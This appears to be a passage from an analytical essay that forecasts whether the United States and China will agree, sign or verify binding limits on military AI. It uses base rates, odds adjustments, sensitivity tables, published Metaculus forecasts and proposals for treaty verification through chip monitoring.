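An earlier forecast about the same talks is hard to score because it gives no numerical probabilities. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, October 2025) said it was likely that the experts "might not reach a consensus" and that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The second prediction was right. The first looks too pessimistic after the September text, but "likely" and "might" together are compatible with almost any outcome.

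### Question B: a binding limit signed by the end of 2036

For an agreement to count, both governments must sign or otherwise formally accept a published text that legally binds them and forbids or restricts at least one military use of AI. The agreement can include other countries, and it can count without US Senate approval.

The text has to be public because nobody could score a forecast against a secret one. Wehsener and colleagues' forecasters faced this problem when they estimated whether the United States would build neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, into its nuclear command system by 2028. One forecaster put the chance of this at 60 per cent, but the chance that the public would find out if it happened at only 35 per cent, so the chance of both was 21 per cent.

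The forecast uses the pooled base rate for twelve weapons, which is a 25 per cent chance of agreement within ten years of the start of talks.

| Step | Factor | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, all twelve cases | | 0.33 | 25% |
| One narrow limit is enough | × 2 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Rough parity and regular contact | × 1.25 | 0.83 | 45% |
| Little appetite for binding rules | × 0.4 | 0.33 | 25% |
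| Compliance is hard to check | × 0.5 | 0.17 | 14% |

The largest upward adjustment reflects how little the question requires. Turning the Lima statement into a treaty would be enough, and the two governments could do that without giving up anything their armed forces are known to want.

The contacts of September and November 2026 raise the estimate less, because earlier emergency lines did not lead to arms control. A single factor of 0.4 covers the refusal to sign the REAIM declaration in Spain, American resistance in Geneva and the lack of new great-power limits since 2010, because all three are largely signs of the same reluctance.

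The last factor is the most debatable. The twelve cases include the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, so the base rate already reflects some limits that nobody can check. A reader who thinks this adjustment is unnecessary would leave the forecast at 25 per cent.

### Question C: a verified limit in force at the end of 2046

Here, "agreed verification" means the text sets out how each side may check the other's compliance. SALT I would qualify, because each superpower promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to count its launchers. The agreement must be in force on 31 December 2046, so one that ended before then would not count.

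For this question it is clearer to break the outcome into stages and multiply. Each probability assumes that the previous stages have succeeded.

| Stage | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries sign a binding limit by 2046 | 27% | 27% |
| A limit they sign has agreed verification | 20% | 5.5% |
| It enters into force in time | 80% | 4.4% |
| It is still in force at the end of 2046 | 90% | 3.9% |

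The first figure extends question B. At the pooled rate, the chance of agreement within twenty years is 43 per cent. Question B's adjustments together halve the odds, which reduces the chance to 27 per cent.

The second estimate is based on few historical cases. Seven weapons in the reference class came under a binding limit. Only nuclear weapons came under one with agreed verification within twenty years of their first limit, when SALT I followed the test ban. That is one in seven, or 14 per cent. The illustration uses 20 per cent because researchers have already drafted ways to monitor AI.

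The most detailed of these drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. This is comprehensive control, well beyond question C, but the draft gives an idea of what verification would involve.

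Their system relies on monitoring the specialised chips used to train AI. Governments would first locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and then track every new one. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations would be illegal, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Some 2025 models exceeded the upper threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

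Inspectors with this kind of access could estimate how much computing went into a military system, but not whether a person had approved its targets. Verifying a limit on use would therefore require other methods, such as examining the weapon's controls. Both governments would also have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

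The last two stages are entry into force and survival to 2046. The estimate of 80 per cent for entry into force may be too high, since the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty still has not taken effect after thirty years. The estimate for survival is 90 per cent because a treaty reached in the next twenty years would probably still be young in 2046. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years and New START fifteen.

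An AI treaty might be easier to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes restrictions for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing them. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a large AI data centre. The notice is short so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Such terms would raise the first probability in the table, because governments would be more willing to sign, but lower the last.

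### How far the answers move

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 14% | 4% |
| Start the clock in 2013 | 13% | 4% | 1% |
| Start the clock in 2024 | 33% | 27% | 4% |
| Count only successful attempts | 37% | 60% | 13% |
| AI's speed makes limits impractical | 13% | 9% | 2% |
| AI's speed hastens agreement | 37% | 27% | 7% |

For question A, the two start dates replace the whole calculation with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in n years, and every yearly chance seemed equally plausible at first, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

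m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Thirteen years of talks without an instrument give a probability of 2 ÷ 16, or about 13 per cent, that there will be one in the next two years. Counting only the three years since the experts began drafting in 2024 gives 2 ÷ 6, or 33 per cent.

The start date matters for question B because agreements in the reference class became much rarer after thirteen years of talks. A forecaster who counts from the CCW's 2013 mandate should use the lower rate for those later years, which gives 7 per cent before adjustments. If the count starts from the first US–China talks on AI, in May 2024, the whole period to 2036 falls within the first thirteen years, and the base rate is 42 per cent. There are reasonable arguments for both dates. After adjustments, the forecast is 4 per cent counting from 2013 and 27 per cent counting from 2024. The choice matters less for question C because, even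 counting from 2024, most of the second decade falls after the thirteenth year of talks.

The rows on speed use simple assumptions. For B and C, limits either become impractical at a rate of 10 per cent a year or become twice as likely to be agreed each year. For A, the odds halve if new weapons make the experts' definition obsolete, and double if accidents push governments to act faster.

Changing several assumptions at once could move the answers further, though some combinations are less plausible than others. Reasonable ranges are about 10 to 40 per cent for A, 4 to 30 per cent for B and 1 to 15 per cent for C. The top of the range for C requires a higher estimate of how often binding limits include verification. If 70 per cent of them did, as might be true of later treaties between Washington and Moscow, the answer would be 14 per cent. A forecaster who expects AI to surpass the best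 human researchers within a few years should also distrust any rate based on agreements about mines and lasers and applied over two decades.

Another way to find a range is to ask several people to choose the factors separately. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which subject experts and skilled forecasters did something similar for nuclear war. The organisers treated how much participants disagreed as a rough guide to the uncertainty.

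### Published forecasts

Few published forecasts cover AI treaties, and none matches these three questions. Most are on Metaculus, where anyone can submit a probability. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) has separate forecasts for several deadlines, as does the version limited to signature, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* lists later figures for the signature question. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is a play-money market on a halt to developing the most advanced AI.

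| What must happen | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US signs a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" before 2031 | December 2024 | 11% |
| Same question | October 2025 | 5% |
| US and China are party to a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" before 2030, 2035 or 2040 | July 2025 | 19%, 30%, 40% |
| US and China sign such a treaty before 2030, 2035 or 2040 | January 2025 | 35%, 59%, 71% |
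| Same question | August 2025 | 26%, 40%, 50% |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% |
| International moratorium on frontier AI, with serious enforcement, before 2034 | March 2026 | 23% |

The Metaculus forecast on autonomous weapons is fairly consistent with the estimate for A, a binding CCW protocol by the end of 2028. Both are 5 per cent, but the Metaculus forecast is for the United States signing a prohibition before 2031, and neither event implies the other.

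The Metaculus forecasts for US–China treaties are well above the 14 per cent for B. They cover a different kind of agreement, because a treaty on civilian AI would count but a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons might not. They also predate the meetings of autumn 2026. A reader who trusts Metaculus could average its 30 per cent for 2035 with the 14 per cent for B and forecast 22 per cent.

Forecasts from small crowds deserve less trust. Only 19 people had forecast the signature question when the estimate for 2035 was 59 per cent, and it fell to 40 per cent within seven months. An even thinner market, Manifold's *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23*, gave a 29 per cent chance in February 2025 that states with half the world's people would sign such a treaty by 23 March, even though no treaty was ready to sign.

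Other forecasting organisations do not seem to have asked about an AI treaty. These include the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which covers geopolitical events and competition in AI, and Good Judgment, a company known for its "superforecasters". The closest question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is whether a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, which one country could do alone.

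### Errors and how to spot them

The easiest error is to count a declaration as a treaty. Writers often call the Lima statement an agreement, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) does. This is normal usage, but the statement is not binding. Some forecasting questions are deliberately written to use the looser meaning. A Good Judgment Open (2025) question about US–China trade counted a joint statement as an agreement, and under a similar rule for military AI, the Lima statement might have settled question B in 2024. A forecaster who cannot name the article of the text that creates an obligation has probably mistaken a declaration for a treaty.

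Choosing the start date after seeing the answer is harder to detect, because there is usually a good reason for the chosen date. A warning sign is that the same reason would support another date that the forecaster never tried. It helps to write down the date before doing the arithmetic and to publish the result for at least one alternative date.

If every attempt in a forecaster's list of cases ends in a treaty, the forecaster has left out the failed attempts. In question B, this error raises the answer from 14 to 60 per cent, more than any other change tested here.

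Two adjustments count the same evidence twice when both would disappear if one fact turned out to be false. Suppose a forecaster cut the odds in question B once because the United States opposed a treaty mandate in Geneva, and again because it refused the declaration in Spain. If each cut multiplied the odds by 0.4, the second would lower the answer from 14 to 6 per cent, though both events mostly reflect one government's dislike of new rules. Double counting can also make a forecast too high. The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding came from the same improvement in relations between Trump and Xi, so raising the odds separately for each would count that improvement twice.

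Anyone who gives the same probability to "signed by 2046" and "in force at the end of 2046" is assuming that an agreement, once signed, is permanent. Finke surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty, but most had rules for a member that wanted to leave.

### Events that should change the forecasts

The table shows roughly what each forecast should become after a single event. A dash means that the forecast should change little or that the question will already have closed.

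| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 23% | 14% | 4% |
| The United States and Russia accept a common draft in Geneva in 2027 | 50% | 17% | – |
| Supporters of a treaty begin negotiating outside the CCW | 15% | – | – |
| Washington and Beijing publish a joint definition of "major military actions" | – | 20% | 5% |
| One leader suspends a military use of AI and invites the other to follow | – | 30% | 8% |
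| Both governments acknowledge a deadly accident with military AI | 28% | 22% | 6% |
| Inspectors identify a restricted system in a joint trial without seeing its software | – | 20% | 12% |
| American and Chinese forces fight over Taiwan | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| No formal US–China negotiation by the end of 2031 | – | 5% | 3% |

After the failure of 2021, a campaigner told Fortune (2021) that the sixty or so countries that wanted a ban should decide whether to start a parallel process outside the CCW, where consensus rules could not block them. Such a process would probably draw effort away from Geneva, but it would barely affect B because the United States and China would be unlikely to join.

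Experts broadly agree on the direction of two of these changes. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which received 362 responses between April and June 2026. More than 70 per cent of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make global AI rules more coherent, and 53 per cent thought a US–China conflict would fragment them. The respondents did not estimate the chance of a treaty.

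These figures should not simply be added together, because one event may cause another. If a leader suspends a weapon after an accident, the suspension is partly a response to the accident, so it should change the forecast by less than the table shows.

A forecaster can also check whether the planned changes are consistent, because today's probability should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the United States and Russia have a one in four chance of accepting a common draft in 2027, which would raise A to 50 per cent. If they don't accept one, A has to fall to 14 per cent, because a quarter of 50 plus three quarters of 14 equals the current 23. Someone who plans to raise the forecast on good news but not lower it otherwise should have started with a higher number.

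The forecasts should also fall simply because time passes. If nothing happens for five years and the yearly chance stays the same, B falls from 14 to about 7 per cent by the end of 2031, because only half the period remains. The table's 5 per cent is slightly lower because five years without a formal negotiation would also suggest that neither government wanted one.
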